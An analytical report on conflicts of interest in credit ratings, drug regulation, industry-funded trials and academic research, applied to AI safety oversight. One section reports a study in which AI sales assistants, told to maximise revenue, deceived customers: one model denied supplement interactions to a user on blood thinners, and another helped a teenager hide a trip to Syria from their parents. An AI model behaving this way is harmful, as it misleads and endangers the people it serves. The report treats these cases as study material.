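Charging investors for ratings does not remove the conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to rise. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings shifted towards the positions their paying clients held, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Having an AI model's customers pay the checker would have a similar weakness, because many customers want the model to stay on sale.

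The dispute over S&P suggests that an AI developer may give a reviewer it has chosen more access to its models, staff and unpublished results than it would give one it hadn't chosen. A rule that stopped developers from paying their reviewers might therefore make reviews less biased but also less well informed, unless the rule also guaranteed access.

### Drug reviews, fees and deadlines

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In 1992 it gained the power to collect large fees from the companies whose products it reviews. In exchange, it promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, fees paid for about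 half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline with other drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. In their original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

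The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures from its own records. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, an approval close to the deadline would be weak evidence that the review was rushed.

Carpenter admitted that the article had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed some as well. He released his data and corrected the figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. These percentages represent only about 13 and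 11 drugs, so the classification of a few drugs matters, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined nearness to the deadline differently.

A harder problem is that reviewers may take longest over drugs that worry them. Those drugs would then tend both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later, even if the deadline didn't affect the quality of the review.

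The comparison also reveals little about the effect of the fees. The FDA reviewed all of these drugs under the fee system, so fees alone cannot explain why some turned out worse than others. To measure the effect of fees, researchers would need to compare similar drugs reviewed with and without them, under the same deadline.

Deadlines can do harm even when no company pays for them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) covers drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.64% of them in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major national holidays, although the regulators had no explicit quotas or rewards for meeting these dates. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly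 more reported harms, including hospitalisations and deaths. The link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

Cohen and colleagues think that regulators rush to finish pending work before a natural stopping point and check less carefully as a result. The industry's fees came with a timetable, so if this is right, they may have affected safety without making any reviewer favour a company. Patients may still have gained overall, since faster reviews also bring good drugs to them sooner. A launch date could put the same pressure on an AI company's safety team, even if its members earn fixed salaries and have no stake in sales.

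### Bias in honest judgements

Some of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false, but a conflict of interest can also affect people who are trying to be accurate. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They developed the theory after a series of American financial scandals to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict has compromised them.

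*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. The participants were 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts were acceptable. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

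A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the imagined employer had no effect, so the evidence is fairly weak on its own. The auditors' estimates of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. But real, paying clients might have a stronger influence, because nobody's income depended on the answers in this study and the auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form described the study as being about independence and bias, and the auditors had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

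In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers bargained over the sale of a fictional company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers first gave a public opinion of the company's value, then a private estimate to the experimenters. They earned a $3 bonus if the private estimate came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. This gave advisers a reason to drop any deliberate slant toward their clients. The private estimates were still biased, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their public opinions. The bonus was small and the volunteers were mostly young and not professional advisers, so larger rewards or more experience might have reduced the bias.

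If people sincerely believe their biased judgements, rewarding them for accuracy may help less than it did in Gujarat. An auditor who has been making up pollution readings can respond to a bonus by taking the measurements, but an accountant who honestly thinks a doubtful accounting treatment is acceptable has no obvious error to correct. A bonus might still encourage the accountant to take a second look.

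Judging whether an AI model has reached a risk threshold is often more like auditing a company's accounts than taking a pollution reading, because the staff who decide may have to weigh mixed test results and guess how a determined attacker would behave. They could lean towards the answer that lets a product go on sale, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. If so, it matters a good deal who appoints them, and assurances of their good faith are only limited comfort.

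### Disclosing the conflict

Advisers are often told to disclose conflicts of interest so that listeners can allow for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2005 that this could backfire. In their abstract, reproduced by Decision Science News, they suggest that disclosure may increase bias because advisers feel "morally licensed". An adviser who has given a warning may feel that it is fair to exaggerate. The listener knows that the advice may be biased but not by how much.

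Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied the problem further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sah repeated their main experiment in 2019. She again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest than when they did not disclose it. Like Cain and colleagues, she found little or no effect on the people who received the advice. They did not discount it more, but their estimates did not become less accurate either. The evidence that disclosure makes advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves listeners worse off.

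Disclosure has reduced bias in some other experiments. It can help when listeners find out afterwards whether the advice was good and advisers have a reputation to protect, or when listeners can punish bad advice. Sah herself found less bias in medical settings, where professional norms put the patient first. Critics say the disclosures in some of the more hopeful laboratory experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

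In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers tell clients how much jars of coins were worth, and gave the advisers an incentive to talk up a particular jar. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This may not apply to AI developers, because a client can eventually count the coins in a jar, but outsiders may never learn whether a developer's safety judgement was sound.

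An AI developer's disclosure of its revenue is still useful, because outsiders cannot study the effect of money they do not know about. But admitting a commercial interest does not make the developer's safety judgements more reliable, and it might even make its staff a little less careful.

### AI models with instructions to sell

Commercial pressure can also affect the AI models themselves. In *The Missing Red Line* (March 2026), Petrova and Burden tested eight models as sales assistants. They wrote 32 scenarios, such as a customer on medication asking about a food supplement, and ran each with five sets of instructions. The mildest set had no sales goal. The most extreme made revenue the only measure of success and told the model to leave out warnings that might put a customer off. A second AI model played the customer, and a third scored the conversations for harm.

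Under the most extreme instructions, six of the eight models seriously harmed or deceived the customer in 17% to 41% of scenarios. Grok 4.1, for example, told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. GPT-5.2 did so in 2% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater, and five did significantly worse.

Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which is a conflict of interest. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios, and both rated Claude models higher by similar margins. Human scores on 100 conversations also agreed closely with the judge's. The failure rates may not apply to newer models. Some failures also did not come from sales pressure. In one conversation with no sales goal, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a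 secret trip to Syria and deceive their parents about it.

The test measures how models behave when a business gives them harmful instructions. It does not show whether the models' developers loosened any restrictions for money, since Petrova and Burden wrote the sales instructions themselves and no developer had to choose between revenue and safety. An assistant that follows an explicit order to sell also differs from a person who slowly comes to believe what an employer would like to hear. The results still matter to developers that sell derived products, because the businesses that buy them will write their own sales instructions. Safeguards that depend on a model's training may fail under those instructions, even if the developer never relaxes its own rules.

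## Drug trials paid for by the drug's maker

Drug companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and the average late-stage trial costs $35 million, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). Governments and universities run enough of the other trials for researchers to compare them with company-funded ones.

### Results and conclusions

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Its results are given as risk ratios, meaning the share of one group with some feature divided by the share of the other group with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

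| Feature | Risk ratio, industry-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

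If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies did. For harms, the confidence interval (the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well) is so wide that favourable results could be a third less common with industry funding or almost three times as common. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as very low for harms and moderate for efficacy.

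Industry-funded studies were also more likely to have conclusions that did not match their results. A doctor who reads only the conclusion would probably get too favourable an impression of the product.

Standard quality checks would not have revealed a problem. The reviewers found no difference between industry studies and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, kept track of those patients or chose which outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

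The reviewers conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but their comparison cannot prove cause, because companies and universities test different things. A company may drop weak drugs early and spend its money on the promising ones, compare its drug with a poor rival, or run larger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. Each of these would raise the share of favourable results even if nobody distorted any trial.

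In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. Among the 95 trials funded by companies, the odds of a significant result in favour of the drug under test were about 20 times higher when its own maker had paid for the trial, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times higher.

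Odds ratios look more dramatic than risk ratios. If 10% of trials favoured a drug when someone else paid, odds 20 times higher would raise that to about 69%. The estimate of 20 is very imprecise, and any ratio from about 4 to 93 fits the data. When Bero and colleagues compared all industry-funded trials with all the others, they found no clear difference. Makers of both drugs had paid for trials, so their biases probably offset each other. Researchers who record only whether a company paid, not which one, can therefore miss a large effect.

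### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom compared trials of exactly the same drugs. The main analysis uses 509 published, randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for many trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. With so few trials, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight, so Oostrom combined results from many such pairs of drugs.

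A comparison of paroxetine (Paxil) with placebo illustrates the method. In trials linked to paroxetine's maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of two points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for this pair is the difference between the two advantages, or 14 points.

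The main calculation does this for all pairs at once:

y = α + β·S + γ·X + G + ε

Here y is how well a drug did relative to placebo, or to the least effective treatment if the trial had no placebo. S is 1 if the drug's maker was involved in the trial and 0 otherwise, and β is the sponsorship effect. X covers the year of publication and the scale doctors used to measure symptoms. G sets a separate baseline for each drug in each pair, so Oostrom compares trials of Effexor against Prozac only with one another. α is a constant, and ε is what the other terms don't explain.

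Oostrom estimates the sponsorship effect, β, at 0.17 standard deviations, a unit that makes different symptom scales comparable. The average advantage of a drug over its comparison was 0.35, so the sponsorship effect was about half as large. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, where the average likelihood was 39%.

Oostrom's estimate of the effect depends on the method and on which trials are included. It falls to 0.14 after adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market, and to 0.10 when larger trials get more weight. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which could be chance. It rises to 0.25 where different companies had funded trials of the same pair of drugs. This fits the statin results, since each company has a reason to want its rival's drug to look worse.

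Differences in trial design seem to explain little of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients, but their doses, lengths and numbers of patients were similar, and their patients were about equally ill at the start. Oostrom used these features to predict how well each drug should have done, and the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the effect. The margin of error extends to 45%, though, and the data leave out some features, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

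Unpublished trials explain more of the sponsorship effect. When Oostrom added results from 77 of them to the analysis, the effect shrank by 20%. Trials were more likely to be published in a journal if a sponsored drug did well, while the results for unsponsored drugs made little difference.

Oostrom could find no results for many other trials. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one with known results. If each of the 77 unpublished trials is counted as four, the sponsorship effect falls by about half. If four trials took place for every one in the whole sample, the effect falls by about 90%.

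Oostrom concludes that selective publication explains most of the effect. That is plausible, but the 90% figure is weakly supported. To reach it, Oostrom had to count each known unpublished trial 19 times and assume that the undiscovered trials resemble the known ones.

### Registering trials in advance

A public list of trials should make it harder for companies to hide unfavourable ones. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to publish trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients, a practice called pre-registration. A register also usually records which outcomes the researchers plan to measure, so readers can notice if the outcomes change later.

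Oostrom estimates the sponsorship effect at 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was close to zero in pre-registered trials and 0.19 in the rest, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Only 12% of the sample was pre-registered.

Over the same years, attitudes to openness also shifted, and a 2007 law required companies to report the results of many trials. Oostrom cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of registration. Estimates put compliance with the law below 50%, and as of 2020 regulators had never imposed a fine.

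### How unfavourable trials disappear

Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They state in advance how they will collect and analyse the data, and later report results based on those methods. They also submit the raw data so that the agency's statisticians can check the analysis. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal.

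Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published record. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of them appeared in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Researchers published three of those as not positive and 11 as though they were positive, and left 22 unpublished. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive.

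The 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as positive each highlighted a favourable result instead of the outcome the researchers had planned to judge the drug by. Nine left out the planned outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

The average benefit over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, and all 12 drugs looked better in the journals. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 by the FDA's figures. Roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration therefore came from unpublished trials and 0.04 from the way researchers reported the published ones.

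Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's results suggest that companies withheld at least some of them. If journals had simply been rejecting disappointing results, they should have rejected those from unsponsored trials too, but Oostrom found little sign of that.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

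| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that researchers reported openly | 11% | 47% |
| Average benefit in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The exaggeration halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared among doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The problems were concentrated in two of the four drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Five unsuccessful trials of vilazodone remained unpublished. For desvenlafaxine, researchers combined two unsuccessful trials in a single article and changed how they handled patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result.

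New rules probably helped, but the 2008 findings and several lawsuits had also drawn attention to antidepressants, so their makers may have been unusually careful. The update covers few drugs and does not examine side effects.

A recent case suggests that the practice has not ended. *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* describes a trial behind the FDA's approval of the antidepressant Auvelity. Kennedy, the doctor who wrote it, says that the FDA judged the trial negative but that the American Journal of Psychiatry had published it as clearly positive. Kennedy published a letter on the case in the same journal in 2026. One disputed trial shows little about how common this is now.

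### Vioxx

The studies above mostly measure whether a drug works. Underreporting harm is closer to what people fear from an AI developer, but far fewer studies compare harms systematically. Much of the evidence comes from individual drugs, and lawsuits uncovered a good deal of it. These cases are therefore probably among the worst, and they cannot show how often companies behave this way.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 it completed a trial with about 8,000 patients that compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with four who took naproxen. The article on the trial in the New England Journal of Medicine that November included only 17 of the 20 and suggested that naproxen might have protected patients' hearts. That explanation was hard to rule out because no group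 in the trial took a placebo.

In 2005, the journal's editors published an expression of concern, a formal warning that readers should not fully rely on an article. They said at least two of the authors had known about the three missing heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors replied that these heart attacks happened after the trial's cut-off date for counting heart problems. But that date was about a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems, so the trial counted the drug's benefits for longer than its harms.

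The FDA, unlike the journal's readers, already knew of the three heart attacks when the article appeared. Even so, Vioxx's label did not describe the trial's heart findings until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx.

Psaty and Kronmal studied documents from the Vioxx lawsuits and reported in 2008 on two trials of the drug in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. By April 2001, Merck's own analysis had found significantly more deaths among patients on Vioxx than among those on placebo. Merck did not promptly give that analysis to the FDA, and the figures it submitted that summer made the difference look smaller.

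Merck also ran trials for marketing. Oostrom mentions one that Merck began after Vioxx was approved, to show that the drug was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Merck's chief scientist counted it among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

### Study 329

Study 329 compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with depression. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, paid for the study.

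By 1998, the company had acknowledged in an internal document that neither Study 329 nor a second trial had shown that paroxetine worked in young people, and had proposed publishing the favourable parts. The document became public only in 2004.

The 2001 article on Study 329 presented paroxetine as safe and effective. According to MDedge, critics later found that its authors had added new outcomes, played down a main outcome on which paroxetine did not clearly beat placebo, and changed their position on whether the drug had contributed to suicidal thoughts. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes court documents indicating that a writer at a medical communications company produced all the drafts, with limited input from the named authors. The authors deny that the article was ghostwritten. The drug's maker sent copies to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use the FDA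 had never approved.

The company told the FDA that Study 329 was negative, meaning it had not shown that the drug worked, and the agency agreed. Doctors who read the journal got a different account.

New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

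Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the original data in *Restoring Study 329* in 2015. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the drugs did nothing. The researchers also found clinically significant increases in suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and other serious harms among patients on paroxetine.

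To find these harms, they had to go back to the forms on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* reports that they had forms for 34% of the patients, or about 93 people. They reclassified some events that the original researchers had filed under milder terms such as "mood lability". According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, researchers in other antidepressant trials have recorded suicidal thoughts and even suicide attempts as hospital admissions, treatment failures or dropouts.

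Classifying an event takes judgement, and Jon Jureidini, who co-wrote the reanalysis, had been criticising the 2001 article in print since at least 2008. But other researchers can dispute the new classifications only because somebody obtained the forms.

The journal attached no warning to the article until 30 September 2025, when it issued an expression of concern, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. By April 2026 a judge had dismissed the lawsuit and the journal's review was still open, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

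GlaxoSmithKline has since had to post online the results of all the trials it sponsors. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used this complete set of results to examine paroxetine in adults.

Problems in how earlier trials were reported still complicate treatment decisions. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe safety reporting in adolescent trials as incomplete, and they had to examine how much flawed older trials affected their estimates. In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, Plöderl argues that fluoxetine (Prozac) no longer has a meaningful advantage over placebo in young people, although it was the only antidepressant that clearly beat placebo in two influential earlier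 reviews. Plöderl's possible explanations for the decline include selective reporting and sponsorship.

### Company involvement in recent trials

Companies remain heavily involved in the most cited clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 of them. Companies had helped to fund 409, and 364 of those (89%) reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% for trials funded only by industry and 80% for those with other funders as well. These figures do not show how much sponsorship affected the conclusions, because successful trials may attract more citations and the trials that companies co-funded may have differed in kind from those they funded alone.

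A reader cannot always tell how large a part the company played. Only 4.5% of the 600 trials had an industry employee as first author, but company analysts worked on the data in almost half, and in 21% they were the only people who analysed it.

Researchers had made the full protocol available for 92% of trials with only industry funding, compared with 72% of the others. But they had already shared the data for only one of the 303 industry-only trials, compared with 15 of the other 297. Readers can use a protocol to spot a switched outcome, but outsiders need the data to check whether the company's analysts described a suicide attempt as a mood change.

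### The case for company trials

Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs, which defenders of industry trials give as the reason for the companies' better results. Oostrom also found that companies compare these drugs with weaker competitors. Both practices may account for some of the difference that the Cochrane reviewers found, but they cannot explain Oostrom's own estimate, which is based on trials that compare the same drug with the same competitor.

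Drug companies also have a good record on blinding, which is valuable but makes their favourable results harder to explain. In the statin trials, adequate blinding went with fewer favourable results, so if sponsorship made no difference, one might expect well-blinded industry trials to produce fewer favourable results than others.

The best argument for company trials is that many would not happen otherwise. Before a drug is approved, its maker usually runs most of the trials, and few other organisations would pay tens of millions of dollars to test a product that might fail. Patients may be better off with somewhat biased evidence than with none, particularly if readers can allow for the bias. There is some evidence that doctors trust company-funded trials less. But trusting all of them less is a crude correction, since it penalises an honest company as much as one that has hidden trials.

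### What carries over to AI

Like a drug company testing its own drug, a developer testing its own AI model chooses which tests to run, what to compare the model with and which results to publish. An extra test usually costs far less than an extra drug trial, so a developer could run many and report the most reassuring results, which could mislead readers even if every published number were correct.

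Pre-registration would be fairly easy to copy. Before testing, a developer could publish a list of tests and the scores that would count as dangerous. It would also have to specify which version of the model the results apply to, because developers test many unfinished versions for ordinary engineering reasons.

The handling of harms in Study 329 also has a close parallel in AI safety testing. Someone has to judge whether a model's answer would really help a person make a weapon, and a summary score doesn't show how they decided. Outsiders would need to see the answers to check those judgments. But publishing dangerous answers could help someone make a weapon, so an independent body would probably have to examine them in private.

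Figures for the size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials, such as Oostrom's 0.17, cannot be used to estimate how far AI developers understate risk. The best estimates concern whether drugs work, and the closest equivalent in AI is how capable a model is, which customers can partly test for themselves. A model's danger corresponds more closely to a drug's side effects, where the Cochrane reviewers had only four papers and could not tell whether funding mattered.

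Oversight of drug companies and AI developers differs even more. The FDA can see trial plans and raw data, which limits what a drug company can hide, although the Vioxx case shows that the system can be slow and companies can delay handing over important analyses. Rules for AI developers are mostly voluntary, so a developer can often decide which results anyone else sees.

The FDA's records also allowed Turner and colleagues to measure the bias by counting the missing antidepressant trials. Unless someone outside an AI company holds a similar record of all its safety tests, researchers cannot count the missing ones, and failing to find any would be poor evidence that none are missing.

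## Universities and charities that profit from their own discoveries

Unlike drug companies, universities and medical charities do not exist to make a profit, but many now have commercial ties. Researchers have surveyed thousands of scientists about these ties and secrecy, so the evidence on disclosure is broad. Evidence on whether such ties lead universities to accept more danger comes from only a few cases.

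### How a university comes to own part of a company

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities own and license the inventions their staff make with federal research money. A scientist who discovers something useful reports it to the university's technology transfer office, which decides whether to apply for a patent. The office may license the patent to an established company for royalties, or to a new company for shares. The inventor usually receives part of the income and may also co-found the new company.

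Campbell and Bendavid (2003), in *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences*, surveyed the heads of technology transfer offices at the 100 universities with the most money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, and 79 replied. The average office received 66 reports of inventions a year, obtained 22 patents, licensed 16 and helped to start three or four companies. It took in about $5.8 million a year, which is little for a large research university. But a single laboratory may get much of its budget from one company, and a scientist with founder's shares may become rich.

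Companies also pay for university research directly, and their contracts often restrict what scientists can say. A Harvard group that included David Blumenthal and Eric Campbell surveyed 306 life-science companies in 1994, and 210 (69%) replied. *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, an article by members of the group in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 59% of the companies supported university research. More than 80% of those companies said their agreements sometimes required academics to keep results secret before filing a patent.

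### Surveys of secrecy

The Harvard group also surveyed scientists. In 1994 and 1995, 2,052 life scientists at 50 leading American universities responded. In 2000, 1,849 responded from 100 universities, a response rate of 64.5%, and about two-thirds of them were geneticists. The table compares some of the group's results with those of a 2008 survey in Germany.

| Survey and question | With commercial ties | Without |
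|---|---|---|
| US life scientists, 1994–95: research had produced trade secrets | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| US life scientists, 1994–95: took commercial considerations into account when choosing topics | 35% | 14% |
| US geneticists, 2000: usually or always held back unpublished results at conferences | 15% with research funding only, 19% with a personal stake | 12% |
| German researchers, 2008: funding led to a partial or full ban on publishing | 41% | 7% |

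Some scientists have delayed publishing results because they disliked them. Blumenthal and colleagues reported in 1997 that 20% of life scientists had delayed publication by more than six months. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, 28% of those who delayed did so to slow the spread of "undesired results", which is about 6% of everyone surveyed. Scientists waiting for a patent application can publish once it is filed, but a delay meant to keep bad news from spreading has no natural end. Boots, for example, tried to stop researchers at the University of California from publishing a finding that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than cheaper versions.

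Scientists have many reasons for secrecy that don't involve companies. In the 2000 survey, 47% of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published result had been refused at least once in three years. But scientists refused only about 10% of requests, and anyone who makes six requests with a 10% chance of refusal each time has a 47% chance of being refused at least once. Still, 28% of geneticists said refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

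Campbell and Bendavid report that among geneticists who withheld published data or materials, 80% said providing them took too much effort, 64% wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) reports that among geneticists who had withheld results they had not yet published, only 21% called an agreement with an industry sponsor a very important reason.

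American Scientist also separates research funding from personal stakes, such as shares, consulting fees or a seat on a company's board. Scientists with only research funding from industry were about as open with other academics as those with no industry ties, while those with a personal stake were somewhat more secretive. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* describes a later analysis by Blumenthal that also linked withholding to ties beyond research funding.

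In Germany, by contrast, research funding mattered a great deal. *Delay and secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2011) used 1,060 of the 1,404 valid responses to an online survey of researchers at universities and public institutes. It gives no response rate, so it is hard to know how well the sample represents German science. Half of the 341 researchers with some industry funding reported no delay or ban on publication, compared with 85% of the 515 whose outside funding came only from other sponsors.

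Engineers face more publication bans than other researchers and also get more industry money, which could have exaggerated the link between industry money and bans. But the link remains when engineers are counted separately. The study's figures imply that about 60% of engineers with industry money reported a ban, compared with 31% of engineers with other sponsors. Among other researchers, the shares were about 30% for those with industry money and 5% for those with other sponsors.

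The two countries' results are compatible because the surveys covered different things. The Germans described restrictions that came with their funding, often through a contract, while the Americans described how open they chose to be. Contracts can prevent scientists from publishing when they want to, and owning shares can give them a reason to keep quiet even without a contract. AI developers may face both pressures if their staff own shares and their customers or partners require confidentiality.

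Researchers in Germany also faced more restrictions when more of their budget came from industry. After adjusting for field, rank and other differences, Czarnitzki and colleagues estimate that an average researcher had a 25.3% chance of a delay or ban. If industry's share of that researcher's budget rose by ten percentage points, the chance would rise to 29.7%. Group leaders and researchers with many publications faced fewer restrictions, perhaps because they could bargain for better terms.

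Czarnitzki and colleagues do not claim to have proved that industry money caused the secrecy. Scientists who mind secrecy less, or whose work is more applied, may be more willing to take a company's money. To reduce this problem, they used scientists' opinions of how fairly the European Union's referees judged grant proposals, since those who distrust the referees have more reason to turn to industry. The link between industry funding and secrecy remained, but the check adds little because these opinions predicted industry funding only weakly.

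In 1996, Sheldon Krimsky and colleagues reported that 34% of the articles they examined in 14 journals had a first or last author with a financial interest in the work. Almost none of the articles mentioned that interest, according to The Scientist's *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support*.

### Patents and the number of papers

Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting*, followed 3,862 academic life scientists and found that patenting increased the number of papers a scientist published and slightly improved their quality. If commercial work made scientists much more secretive, patenting might be expected to reduce publication instead. Patenting may also have shifted research towards commercially interesting questions. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the common fear that academic patenting damages public research is "misplaced".

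A simple comparison could have produced this result even if patenting had no effect, because better scientists may both patent and publish more. In an invented example, 100 star scientists each publish six papers a year, and 40 of them hold patents. Another 900 scientists each publish two papers a year, and 90 of them hold patents. The scientists with patents average 3.2 papers and the others 2.3, even though patenting changed no one's output.

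To deal with this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated how likely each scientist was to patent, given that scientist's record. They gave more weight to scientists who patented when it was unlikely, or who didn't when it was likely. In the example, a star with a patent would count 2.5 times because 40% of stars have one, and an ordinary scientist with a patent would count ten times because only 10% do. Scientists with and without patents would then both average 2.4 papers, and the false difference would disappear. In the real data, a difference remained after weighting.

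Weighting can correct only for what researchers can observe. A scientist who has just had an excellent idea will probably soon produce both a patent and several papers, but the scientist's earlier record wouldn't show that idea. Selection could therefore still make patenting seem to help publication more than it does. It could also make industry funding seem more harmful to openness than it is, if secretive scientists seek out that funding.

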